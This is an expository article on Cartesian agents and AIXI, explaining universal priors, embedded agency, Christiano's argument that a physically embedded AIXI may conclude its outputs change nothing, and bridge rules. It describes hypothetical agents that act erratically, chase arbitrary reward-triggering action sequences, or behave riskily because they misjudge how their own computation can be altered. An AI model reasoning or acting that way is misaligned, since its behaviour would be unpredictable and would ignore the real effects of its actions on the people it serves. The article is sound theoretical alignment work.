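# How Cartesian agents can form wrong hypotheses about what they are

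## What a Cartesian agent is and what it can believe about itself

A Cartesian agent is an agent modeled as being outside the world it acts on. It sends actions to the world and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Most mathematical theories of learning agents assume this separation, and for many purposes the assumption is harmless. For example, a chess program doesn't need to model the computer it runs on to play well.

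The difficulty comes when such an agent tries to learn about the physical world as a whole, because that world includes the machine that runs the agent. The agent favours whichever hypothesis best accounts for its experience, and that hypothesis may be false about the agent's own situation. It may imply that the agent's outputs have no effect, or that its surroundings are a simulation, or that nothing in the world could alter its own computation. ("Believes", for an agent of this kind, is shorthand for "gives most of its probability to".)

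Researchers disagree about whether a Cartesian agent would end up with such beliefs. Most of the debate is about AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can run AIXI, but it remains the usual test case because it is almost completely defined, so claims about what it would believe are at least about a definite mathematical object. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though it acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

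### AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the standard version of the exchange. At step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy specifies the next action for every possible history. The agent's goal is a high total reward, with later rewards discounted so that the total stays finite.

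For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program that could be the environment it is interacting with. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes this program as a Turing machine with a one-way input tape that receives the agent's actions, a one-way output tape on which the machine writes observations and rewards, and working tapes on which it can run any simulation. The percept at step t can depend on all actions up to that step, but not on later ones. The probability that environment ν produces percepts e₁…eₜ when it receives actions a₁…aₜ is written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

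AIXI's hypothesis class contains all such environments. Strictly, it contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below (the lower semicomputable environments), which includes everything a computer can simulate. The universal prior gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where the description complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the usual reason for this, which is that there are 2^N possible descriptions of N bits, so any particular long one must get less weight. K(ν) also depends on the programming language (formally, the reference machine), which is one of the few things the definition leaves open.

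Adding up all the environments, each with its weight, yields the mixture ξ from which AIXI makes its predictions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all ν in the class.

When a percept comes in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to multiply the weight of each environment by the probability that environment assigned to the percept. It then calculates the expected total reward of each possible action up to its horizon, averaging over the percepts that could follow at each step and assuming that it will choose the best action after each of them. It outputs the action with the highest expected total. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus with keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, Ockham with preferring the simple ones, Bayes and Solomonoff with the mixture and its prior, and Bellman with the planning.

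For example, suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its percept is only a reward, also 0 or 1. It considers two possible environments, Echo and Noise. Echo returns the action as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this environment in a proof in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and call it the simplest possible. Noise ignores the action and returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the shortest program for Noise takes 2 bits and the shortest for Echo takes 3. Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length matters. The agent outputs 1 and receives a reward of 1.

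| | Noise | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight, 2^(−K) | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Share of the total before the step | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of reward 1 after action 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weight after the step | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of the total after the step | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One observation has offset Echo's extra bit, so the two hypotheses now have equal weight. If the agent plans a single step ahead, action 1 has an expected reward of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and action 0 has 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, so it outputs 1 again. If ten steps in a row go the same way, the odds are 512 to 1 in favor of Echo. A single reward of 0 after action 1 would permanently reduce Echo's weight to zero.

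### The Cartesian boundary

This construction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the universe divides cleanly into an agent and an environment, and that the line between them never moves. The second is that the environment affects the agent only through percepts, and the agent affects the environment only through actions. Soares pictures a wall with two slits in it, one for sensory information coming in and one for motor signals going out. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that in the classical approach an agent is just two channels, and no physical world appears in the picture.

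Real machines routinely break the second assumption. In Soares's example, a game he calls Heating Up, a box holds ten prizes. Action P takes one of them, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but the agent can only find out how to do X through a very large computation, and the box destroys its contents if a thermometer detects too much heat coming from the agent. Two agents could both output X at the same step, one after a long search and the other because its designers had built the answer in. The box would respond to them differently. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the symbol X, so it must respond to both agents in the same way, which means no environment in the class can represent the Heating Up game.

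The boundary also means that AIXI's hypotheses never have to account for the agent's actions, which matters even more for what follows. Leike and Hutter state explicitly that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. It gives the probabilities of percepts given the actions, but does not assign probabilities to the actions themselves. In the table above, for example, no row contains the probability that the agent would output 1.

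Other agents use hypotheses that must predict both their actions and their rewards. In such an agent, Noise might give action 1 a probability of 9/10, and Echo might give it 1/10. After the same step, the weights are 1/4 × 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/80 for Noise and 1/8 × 1/10 × 1 = 1/80 for Echo. The reward was twice as likely under Echo, but the agent now considers Noise nine times as likely as Echo because it counted its own action as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that works like this under the name joint AIXI, and they note that hypotheses which "prefer" the action taken gain weight in this way.

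The Cartesian boundary lets AIXI consider what would follow from any action, including one it will never take, because every environment program has a well-defined response to every sequence of inputs. An agent that treats its own action as one more fact about the world cannot always do this. If it is certain that it will take the left path, calculating the expected reward given that it goes right requires dividing by a probability of zero. Any replacement for the Cartesian picture has to supply some other account of what the agent's alternatives are, which is a good part of why theorists have kept the picture for so long.

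### Where the criticism came from

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring compared the standard framework to dualism in the theory of mind. They objected that it places the agent's computation, in principle, outside the environment. They warned that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that an outside source might alter its memory or computing device.

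They took the boundary down in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment. At each step it proposes a policy for the next step, and the environment returns the policy that the agent will really have, which may be something else entirely. A separate and unlimited computer still does the agent's thinking. In the space-time-embedded version the environment does that too, so the agent gets exactly as much computation as the world allows it. The value of the agent's state then takes a very short form:

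V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over the possible states πₜ.

Here πₜ is the string of bits that makes up the agent at step t, ρ is a probability distribution over how the world develops, u is a utility function and γₜ is a discount. The formula contains no actions or percepts. The only choice is the initial program, up to some maximum length, which the programmers select before anything runs. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow fixed local rules. The agent is a square of cells, and it scores 1 for every step on which a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest in expectation, given the debris that may drift in.

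The formulation captures embedding completely, but it has serious drawbacks. They observe that when the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is a world that gives it no reward and every other agent full reward. Soares objects that the formula needs a distribution ρ that already expresses the programmers' beliefs about the world, and so offers little guidance on how an agent inside the world should form its own beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter, who are more sympathetic to the tools, think that the most extreme version makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Both complaints seem fair. The formula seems to describe the situation accurately, but nobody can work out from it what a learner in that situation would come to think.

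That question is part of what Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares called naturalized induction, which is induction by a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger used a dialogue to argue that AIXI's defect is its Cartesianism, and that unlimited computing power would not fix it. In a report the following year, Soares called for a formal problem for learners embedded in their environment, analogous to Solomonoff's problem for learners separate from it. He identified three open questions: which worlds to test the learner on, how to score it, and how to weight the worlds.

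Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gave the subject its best-known name and contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and say that AIXI is a good theory of them, but that no comparable theory exists for agents like Emmy. They divide the problems such agents face into four overlapping groups: how to make decisions when one's own action is just a fact about the world, how to model a world too big to fit in one's head, how to build or trust a more capable successor, and how to keep one's own subsystems from working against each other. Wrong beliefs about one's own situation fall mostly under the second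 group and partly under the first.

### A hypothesis about itself, without a word for itself

AIXI's hypotheses are programs with an input tape and an output tape, and no variable or label in the formalism stands for AIXI itself. So it can sound odd to say that AIXI has false beliefs about what it is.

Every environment program implies something about the agent's situation. A reader can work out what it implies by checking where in the computation the bits on the output tape come from and what the bits on the input tape change. For example, a program might simulate a laboratory with a robot in it, copy the state of the robot's camera to the output tape, and write each incoming action into the robot's motor controller. The instructions that pick out the camera and the controller are called a bridge rule in the literature. An agent that gives this program most of its weight believes, in effect,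 that it sees through this camera and moves this arm. If added instructions make the controller ignore the input tape from step 1,000 onwards, the belief becomes that the agent will lose its arm at step 1,000. If the program instead simulates a larger world in which a computer runs the laboratory as a program, the belief becomes that the agent is living in a simulation.

No program in the class treats the agent's actions as the output of the robot's processor. A program may simulate the laboratory, including that processor down to the last transistor, but the actions still arrive from the input tape. The program can either let them override whatever the simulated processor would have sent to the arm, or let the simulated processor drive the arm and leave the input tape unread. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore built into the form of the hypotheses, and no evidence can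 change it.

AIXI itself never interprets its hypotheses like this. It uses only the percepts they predict. If two programs return the same percepts with the same probabilities for every possible sequence of actions, AIXI treats them as the same environment, even if a reader would describe them differently. A false self-description therefore harms the agent only where it leads to a false prediction about some course of action. This weakens some criticisms of AIXI, since a belief that it is "living in a simulation" would not affect its behaviour unless it changed a prediction. The serious criticisms are about specific actions for which the favoured hypothesis mispredicts a specific percept.

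### A missing hypothesis and an outweighed one

AIXI could come to favour a false hypothesis about its situation in two ways. The true hypothesis may be missing from its hypothesis class, in which case it has no weight and no experience can give it any. Or an adequate hypothesis may be in the class but lose to a wrong one that is shorter or fits as well. Much of the writing on the subject shifts between these two cases without notice.

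No program in AIXI's hypothesis class reproduces AIXI's own behaviour, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the class. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, by default, is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter also construct a limit computable variant that accepts slightly suboptimal actions. For at least some choices of reference machine, this variant is still incomputable, so no program can simulate it.

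Computable approximations of AIXI have the same problem. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs shorter than l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, it runs about a million programs for up to a thousand steps each, so a turn can take around a billion steps. A program that simulates a world containing this inductor must also run for around a billion steps per turn. That is a million times the inductor's limit, so, as Soares remarks, the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

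This absence does less harm than it first appears, because an environment program receives the agent's actions as input and does not need to compute the agent. As long as the rest of the world responds only to those actions, a computable program can describe the response. Leike and Hutter have this sort of case in mind when they call it a rather weak assumption that the true environment is in so large a class. The true environment falls outside the class when percepts depend on the agent's computation in some other way, such as through the heat it produces or through another agent of the same kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another AIXI, the environment as a whole is no longer lower semicomputable, and the first AIXI does not consider it. A learning problem is called realizable when the true process is in the class, so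 Wyeth and Hutter treat the embedded agent's problem as unrealizable.

Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, has a strong guarantee if the true source of its data is in its hypothesis class. If a predictor that already knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E. When the source is outside the class, the agent still shifts weight towards the programs that have predicted best so far, but nothing ensures that they will keep predicting well. Fixing this requires changing which hypotheses the learner can consider. One line of work gives AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets agents model agents as powerful as themselves. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is meant to analyse learners that cannot assume the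 true environment is in their class.

A true hypothesis can also be in the agent's class but be outweighed by a false one. In the toy environments, this can happen if we add a third program to Echo and Noise. Echo-then-stop behaves like Echo for 1,000 steps and returns a reward of 0 ever after. Suppose it is true and takes 13 bits, ten more than Echo. The two programs make identical predictions for the first 1,000 steps, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at their prior value of 1,024 to 1 in favor of Echo, as it would even after a million steps of agreement. At step 1,001 the agent outputs 1 and receives 0, which rules out Echo. The agent had the true hypothesis in its class the whole time but acted on it one step late. This is ordinary learning if the agent loses only a little reward at that step, but if an anvil lands on its processor then, it has no chance to act on what it learned.

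Bensinger's dialogue contains both errors, the missing hypothesis and the outweighed one. Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, first describes a missing hypothesis. He tells Xia, AIXI's defender, that the dependence of AIXI's behaviour on a physical object "isn't even in its hypothesis space". Xia answers that any naturalistic reasoner one could build would be a computer program, so AIXI already considers it and will promote it if it predicts better. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* likewise objected that naturalized induction, if it is a program, is in AIXI's class by definition. In response to Xia, Rob argues instead that for every program in the class that reasons like a physicalist, some simpler program matches it on all past data and then makes non-naturalistic predictions. He is now describing an outweighed hypothesis, which needs a different defence.

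It is also less well supported. Incomputability is a theorem, whereas the claim that the wrong program is always simpler depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written down. Another commenter on Bensinger's essay reasonably asked why he was so sure that the wrong view has the shorter description. In the toy case, the true program was longer because the stop at step 1,000 was an arbitrary addition. But in a program that simulates physics, a broken motor stops moving things without any extra instructions, and the program would need an extra rule for the agent's influence to survive the breakage. Whether the wrong program is shorter depends on the belief in question and on what the program already contains.

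The two errors can also combine. Even without the exact truth, the hypothesis class contains computable worlds that come close to it, such as one in which a robot runs a good approximation of AIXI and is affected by what happens to it. Such a hypothesis might guide the agent perfectly well if it has enough weight. AIXI's absence from its own class therefore proves less than its critics have sometimes suggested. It guarantees that the winning hypothesis about an embedded AIXI will be inexact somewhere, but whether the inexactness matters depends on the weights.

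## Why the agent may conclude that its outputs change nothing

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) describes a case in which the wrong hypothesis gets far more weight than the alternatives. Critics of AIXI had already warned that a physical version might take itself apart for spare parts or fail to recognise itself in a mirror. Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought these problems were mild by comparison. He expected the agent to learn how physics works, come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and behave erratically from then on.

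### Two programs that predict the same percepts

Christiano imagines a computer in an indestructible box, running some approximation of AIXI. One wire brings percepts in and another carries actions out. The universe follows simple laws from a simple starting state, and the agent can infer both. He also pretends, at first, that the agent performs perfect Solomonoff induction even though it runs on a physical computer. The box rules out physical damage, so only the agent's beliefs about its wires can go wrong.

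Two programs are natural candidates for its best hypothesis:

- Model 1 simulates the universe, sets the output wire to whatever the agent outputs, and returns what arrives on the input wire.
- Model 2 simulates the universe, never reads the agent's outputs, and returns what arrives on the input wire.

In Model 2, the simulated universe contains the box, and the computer inside the box runs the agent's code. That computer calculates the same output as the agent and sends it down the wire by ordinary physical means. The wire therefore carries the right signal in both models, although in Model 1 the signal comes from the input tape rather than the simulated computer. A commenter on the essay took Model 2 to mean that someone had cut the output wire, and objected that the agent would soon find out, but the wire is intact in Model 2.

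Suppose the output wire switches a lamp that the agent can see through a camera. At step 50 the agent outputs 1 and the lamp comes on. Both models predicted this, Model 1 because it wrote a 1 onto the wire and Model 2 because the simulated computer sent a 1. But before acting, the agent also had to consider outputting 0. The lamp would then have stayed dark under Model 1 but come on anyway under Model 2, because the simulated computer would still have sent its 1 while the agent's 0 sat unread on the tape. So the models make the same prediction about the action the agent takes but different predictions about the one it doesn't take, and the agent needs predictions about both actions to choose between them.

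The agent could not settle the matter by outputting 0 at step 51. That test would rule out a cruder hypothesis, such as "the lamp is always on", but not Model 2. To run the test, the physical computer has to go through the reasoning that recommends it and then send a 0. The simulated computer goes through the same reasoning and also sends a 0, so both models predict a dark lamp. AIXI has no exploration mechanism outside this reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI explores when it calculates that the information should increase its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

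*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general limitation that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes correctly, but generally not the value of actions it never takes.

### How large the advantage is

Since experience can't separate the two models, their prior weights decide between them. Let u be the number of bits it takes to specify the universe, and i the number it takes to find the input wire and read percepts off it. Both models pay for these. Model 1 also pays r bits to route the agent's outputs onto the output wire. Model 2 pays s bits for whatever the world program still lacks in order to compute those outputs itself. The odds in favour of Model 2 are then

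2^(−(u+i+s)) / 2^(−(u+i+r)) = 2^(r−s).

These odds never move, because both models give every percept in the actual history the same probability.

In Christiano's setting, s is zero. The agent has seen enough of the world that the shortest program for its percepts simulates physics from some early state, and that simulation produces the computer and its software without further instructions. If routing takes 60 bits, the odds favour Model 2 by 2^60 to 1, or about 10^18 to 1.

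Model 2 is the less likely hypothesis when the agent's percepts are simple. A commenter on the essay suggested an agent whose output wire leads to a repeater station that sends each signal back, as in the Echo environment. A program that copies the input tape to the output tape might take 5 bits. A program that doesn't read the tape has no simulated world to draw on, so it has to contain the agent's own code, which might take 2,000 bits. The odds against Model 2 would then be 2^1,995 to 1.

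Christiano answered that a physical simulation of the universe already includes a description of the agent. If the repeater is just one device in a rich world that the agent already observes, the program that simulates this world also computes the repeated signals, and s falls back to zero. So s depends on how much of the world the agent must simulate for other reasons. An agent that has inferred physics therefore has much more reason to adopt Model 2 than an agent with narrow percepts.

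Most realistic agents would be somewhere in between, and here the argument depends heavily on its simplified setting. Christiano says that an agent with only a local and imperfect model of its surroundings would run into similar problems for the same reasons. But he doesn't calculate the case where a local model describes a laboratory in detail and leaves the inside of the box blank. That model would have to add the agent's software, and the added complexity could easily exceed r.

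Christiano's own figure for the advantage, about 10,000 bits, also needs correcting. He gives it as the number of bits needed to define the signals on both wires, given a description of the universe. But Model 2 still has to specify the input wire, as another commenter on the essay pointed out, so part of the 10,000 bits belongs to i and cancels. The commenter suggested that the rest might be little more than the bits needed to describe AIXI's algorithm and a procedure for checking which wire carries the signals AIXI would send. Christiano agreed that specifying the output wire, given the input wire, seems to take substantially fewer than 10,000 bits. He thought the program might not even need a description of AIXI, because it is already given the agent's outputs. Presumably it could look for the wire whose past signals match them. He still considered the number of bits large enough for the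 argument to hold.

If s is really zero, he is right that the exact figure hardly matters. At 100 bits the odds are about 10^30 to 1, and at 30 bits they are still about a billion to 1. The argument is much more sensitive to whether s could be larger than r, and to whether Model 2 keeps losing a little weight as the history grows, because that would eventually erase even a lead of 10,000 bits.

### Why the agent would then act arbitrarily

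An agent that is nearly certain its outputs do nothing might still behave perfectly well. When it compares two actions a and b, the difference in expected reward is a weighted sum over its hypotheses:

V(a) − V(b) = w₁[V₁(a) − V₁(b)] + w₂[V₂(a) − V₂(b)] + …

Under Model 2 every action leads to the same percepts, so the second bracket is zero however large w₂ is, and Model 2 has no effect on which action the agent chooses. If Model 1 were the only other hypothesis, it alone would determine every action, even with a weight of one in 10^30, and the agent would switch its lamp on and off sensibly.

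A commenter on the essay made this point, adding that one might as well remove every program that ignores its input and see what remains. Christiano answers with Model 3, which works like Model 2 except that if the agent ever outputs the sequence 0011011000111010100, the next percept includes a large reward. He calls the example intentionally silly, but Model 3 would not be removed, because it responds to the agent's outputs. It also fits the history exactly as well as Model 2 until the agent outputs that sequence.

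| | Bits beyond u + i | Fit to the history so far | Effect of acting otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | r | Perfect | The signal on the output wire changes, with all its physical consequences |
| Model 2 | s | Perfect | None |
| Model 3 | s, plus the trigger | Perfect | None, except a large reward after one sequence |

The sequence has 19 digits. Suppose the instructions that watch for it and add the reward take another 41 bits, making the trigger 60 bits long. With r at 100 and s at 0, Model 3 is 40 bits shorter than Model 1 and has about a trillion times its weight. The agent therefore gives up whatever the real world offers for 19 steps and outputs the sequence. No reward arrives, which refutes Model 3, and the agent turns to the next program of the same kind, with a different sequence. With these numbers, every sequence of up to 58 digits has a program that outweighs Model 1, and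 there are more than 10^17 such sequences. Christiano argues that programs like these would control the agent's behaviour, though he doesn't expect it to go through them in order, because other programs would have more complicated effects.

Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can produce both effects. For the first, they construct an "indifference prior" from a reference machine on which every program starts with a string of m bits. The machine uses this string to scramble the agent's first m actions before the rest of the program reads them. Across all possible strings, each sequence of actions turns into every possible sequence equally often, so under this prior the first m percepts don't depend on the actions. An agent that cares only about those m steps then has no reason to prefer one policy over another, as in Model 2 with no competing model.

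Their dogmatic prior is closer to Model 3. For a small number ε, it assigns 1/(1+ε) of its weight, nearly all of it, to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows some fixed policy π, but returns zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. An agent that follows π never sees evidence against this environment, so the environment keeps its weight. Departing from π can earn reward only under the remaining share, ε/(1+ε). If the best possible future is worth 1, departing is therefore worth less than ε, and the agent follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. The policy π can be any computable policy, including a foolish one.

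Both theorems depend on specially built reference machines. Leike and Hutter call the one behind the indifference prior unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Christiano makes the much stronger claim, without proof, that an ordinary machine would do something similar in any world where physics also runs the agent.

### Whether the arbitrary models cancel out

A commenter on the essay objected that for every program that adds a reward after some sequence, another subtracts the same reward after the same sequence. The two programs should have the same length, and neither loses weight until the agent tries the sequence, so their effects on the agent's choice should cancel. Christiano had considered this in the essay. He compared it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should determine how a person acts. Critics of the wager reply that equally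 strange possibilities point the other way. Christiano allowed that the strange models might add up to normal behaviour, but thought this extremely unlikely.

A theorem by Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, comes close to what the objection requires. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and define the dual of an environment as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. They show how to modify a universal machine so that each environment is exactly as complex as its dual. Every program for the new machine begins with the keyword POS or NEG, and NEG makes the machine reverse the sign of the rewards.

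But the dual of Model 3 reverses all the rewards, including those the agent has already received, so the first nonzero reward in the history refutes it. Cancellation requires a model that matches Model 3 on the past and reverses only the promised bonus, and Alexander and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover such models. They also built their machine to be symmetric. On other machines, "add" and "subtract" may well differ in length by a bit or two.

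A one-bit difference in program length is enough to prevent cancellation. If the program that predicts a penalty is one bit longer than the program that predicts a bonus, it cancels only half of the bonus. In the example above, the other half still has about 2^39 times the weight of Model 1. The pairs would have to balance to roughly one part in a trillion before Model 1 could guide the agent. The limits on rewards can also upset the balance. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that now receives 0.1 per step could gain 0.9 from a bonus but lose only 0.1 to a penalty. Cancellation seems to merit little confidence unless someone can show why the balance should be so exact.

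Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness failures, objected in a comment on the essay that AIXI would ignore the possibility that the environment computes the agent's actions, because this possibility should cancel out of the expected-utility calculation. The objection is correct for Model 2 but does not affect Model 3.

### Free inputs and imperfect physics

Wyeth's other objection is to the premise that Model 2 is shorter. AIXI's hypotheses don't have to explain its actions, so he concludes in his comment that the argument mainly applies to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or to versions of AIXI that predict their actions and percepts together. Elsewhere he adds that the agent's record of what it chose explains the actions it sees itself performing perfectly, and more simply than physics does, as long as the two match.

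Model 1 receives the actions as input, but it still needs an instruction to put the symbol from the input tape in the right place in a simulated universe at the right time. The length of that instruction is r. Whether this is simpler than a physical explanation depends on whether the program already simulates the agent's computer, so Wyeth is right about the repeater station but wrong about Christiano's universe.

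Another commenter on the essay wondered whether free inputs could help Model 2 instead. A program might omit part of its description of the starting conditions and recover that part from the agent's outputs. Christiano doubted it, because the information in the agent's early outputs comes from its early percepts, which the program has to explain first. He did not account for whatever the outputs reveal about the agent's own code, but it is hard to see how that could save many bits in a universe whose laws already produce the code.

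A more basic problem with the idealised setting is that a perfect Model 2 would have to compute AIXI's incomputable policy, so exact AIXI's hypothesis class doesn't contain it. Christiano begins by pretending that a perfect inductor runs inside a computable universe, which is impossible. This is a weak objection, however, because an incomputable policy may still produce very predictable actions. In the Echo environment, for example, AIXI soon settles on outputting 1, which a trivial program can predict. The obstacle also disappears if the agent's hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter note that this puts the agent and its environments at the same level of incomputability, and that machines with such an oracle can compute the probabilities of both actions and percepts. The ideal agent's class could then contain something very like Model 2.

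The agent's conclusion depends on how well physics predicts it in practice, which is where Wyeth's most interesting reply starts. He defends a modified, off-policy version of AIXI that recalculates what it would have chosen in the past, so it knows its chosen actions with certainty. A physical model of its hardware will usually predict those actions less well. The "free will" hypothesis, under which the agent's choices drive its outputs, therefore gains on the naturalistic one whenever the hardware works reliably and physics predicts it imperfectly.

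The odds formula shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the physical model gives the agent's actual action a probability of q at each step, and the following percept reveals which action it was. After n steps the odds in favour of Model 2 are

2^(r−s) · qⁿ.

When q is 0.99, Model 2 loses about 0.0145 bits per step. At one action per second, a 10,000-bit lead disappears after about 690,000 steps, or eight days, and a 100-bit lead disappears in less than two hours. Model 3 loses bits at the same rate because it relies on the same simulated computer, so the arbitrary hypotheses lose influence along with Model 2. The remaining strange programs extend Model 1 and are longer than it.

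So a small error in the physical prediction is enough to rescue the agent, provided the error persists. If the class contains a program that predicts the hardware exactly, q reaches 1 and the losses stop. Genuine randomness would prevent this. Leike and Hutter mention that an extra exploration component can alleviate the damage from a bad prior, and for a dogmatic prior any departure from π is enough. A deterministic exploration schedule doesn't help against Model 2, because Model 2 can predict the schedule from the physics. But if the agent sometimes lets a truly random bit choose between two actions, Model 2 can give the result a probability of only 1/2, while Model 1 reads it off the input tape. Each such bit that appears in the percepts halves the odds of Model 2 relative to Model 1, so 10,000 of them would cancel a lead of 10,000 bits.

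### An agent that cannot simulate itself

In the second half of the essay, Christiano drops the assumption of perfect induction and considers how a real approximation might avoid the error. His reasoning anticipates part of Wyeth's. The agent is inside its environment, so it can't run a complete simulation of that environment and can never confirm that Model 2 predicts everything correctly. It can check Model 1's prediction about the output wire at almost every step by comparing the signal with its own record, but it has time to check only a few of Model 2's predictions.

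Suppose the wire has carried 20,000 bits and the agent has verified 5,000 of them by simulating its own hardware. If it treats the other 15,000 as coin flips that Model 2 would have had to get right by luck, it deducts 15,000 bits from Model 2, which turns a lead of 10,000 bits into a deficit of 5,000. The agent then believes that its outputs affect the world because it fails to recognise that an algorithm produces them.

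A commenter on the essay thought that no computable approximation could ever entertain Model 2, because running it would require the agent to simulate itself running Model 2, and so on without end. Christiano replied that he can't simulate himself or other people either, but he can still make predictions with a model in which human behaviour follows from physical law. That seems a sufficient answer, because an agent can give weight to a program it can't run.

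Christiano expects most such agents to fall into the error anyway, and he thinks it fragile to rely on an AI behaving well because it has failed to realise something. A competent reasoner would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that the model is correct throughout, rather than treat 15,000 unverified bits as 15,000 separate coincidences. If that probability is one in a thousand, Model 2 loses about 10 bits in total and keeps nearly all of its lead. The part of the agent that does the inference might also use the fact that the outputs come from an algorithm, if only to speed up its calculations. It would then give some probability to the two models being equivalent, and would gradually shift towards Model 2 as it saw more evidence.

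The agent's view of its own hardware may matter most. Suppose a camera shows it a memory register inside the box whose contents determine the signal on the output wire. Model 1 inserts the agent's action at the wire, which comes later in the chain, so it has to predict the register by physics, as Model 2 does. Once the register is known, Model 2 also predicts the wire perfectly, so Model 1's additional r bits give it no predictive advantage. Christiano concludes that seeing even one cause of the wire's signal removes most of Model 1's relative advantage, and that an agent able to observe its own computation would probably adopt the reductionist view.

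A defender of Model 1 could move the point of insertion back to the register, and Christiano concedes that models with subtler forms of control might do better. But this defense gets harder the more the agent can see. The input tape contains only the final action, while a detailed view of the processor shows thousands of intermediate results. To predict those results from the action, the program would have to work out which calculation produced it, and many different calculations could have. Wyeth's reply has the same weakness. It depends on the physical model continuing to mispredict the agent's choices, and a clear view of the calculation behind those choices makes such errors less likely.

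## The cost of describing where the agent sits in the world

Both of Christiano's models needed a bridge rule to find the agent's wires in a simulated universe. A full bridge rule has a percept half, which turns the state of the physical world into what the agent receives, and an action half, which turns the agent's output into a change in the physical world. Model 2 saved bits by leaving out the action half.

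Suppose two robots stand in the same room. A complete physical description of the room, including the laws of nature and the position of every particle, is equally true for both robots, yet they receive different percepts. To predict what one robot will see, a hypothesis must also specify which camera belongs to it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel trace this need for extra information to the modern view that no observer has a privileged role in the universe. They set aside ideas such as the von Neumann–Wigner interpretation of quantum mechanics, which gives consciousness a part in measurement. Kosoy told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that a theory of quantum fields isn't phrased in terms of what her eyes will see when she moves her head two degrees to the right.

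The action half is the stranger of the two because the laws of physics already determine the current in a robot's motor, or at least its probabilities. A rule that sets the current from outside has to override those laws at that point.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger described the problem in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), working from notes by Yudkowsky. He imagines an agent called Cai that sees a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow) and has to predict the next ones. Cai assumes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, whose tiles are black, white or grey and change according to fixed local rules. It also assumes that the colours show it the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in a repeating cycle. After seeing sixteen colours, Cai has at least two ways to explain them.

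Under Hypothesis A, cyan always means a black neighbour, yellow a white one and magenta a grey one, but the laws of the grid have to be complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile. Under Hypothesis B, adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else changes. The bridge rule is more complicated instead, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. Both hypotheses fit the sixteen colours, but they predict different colours after that.

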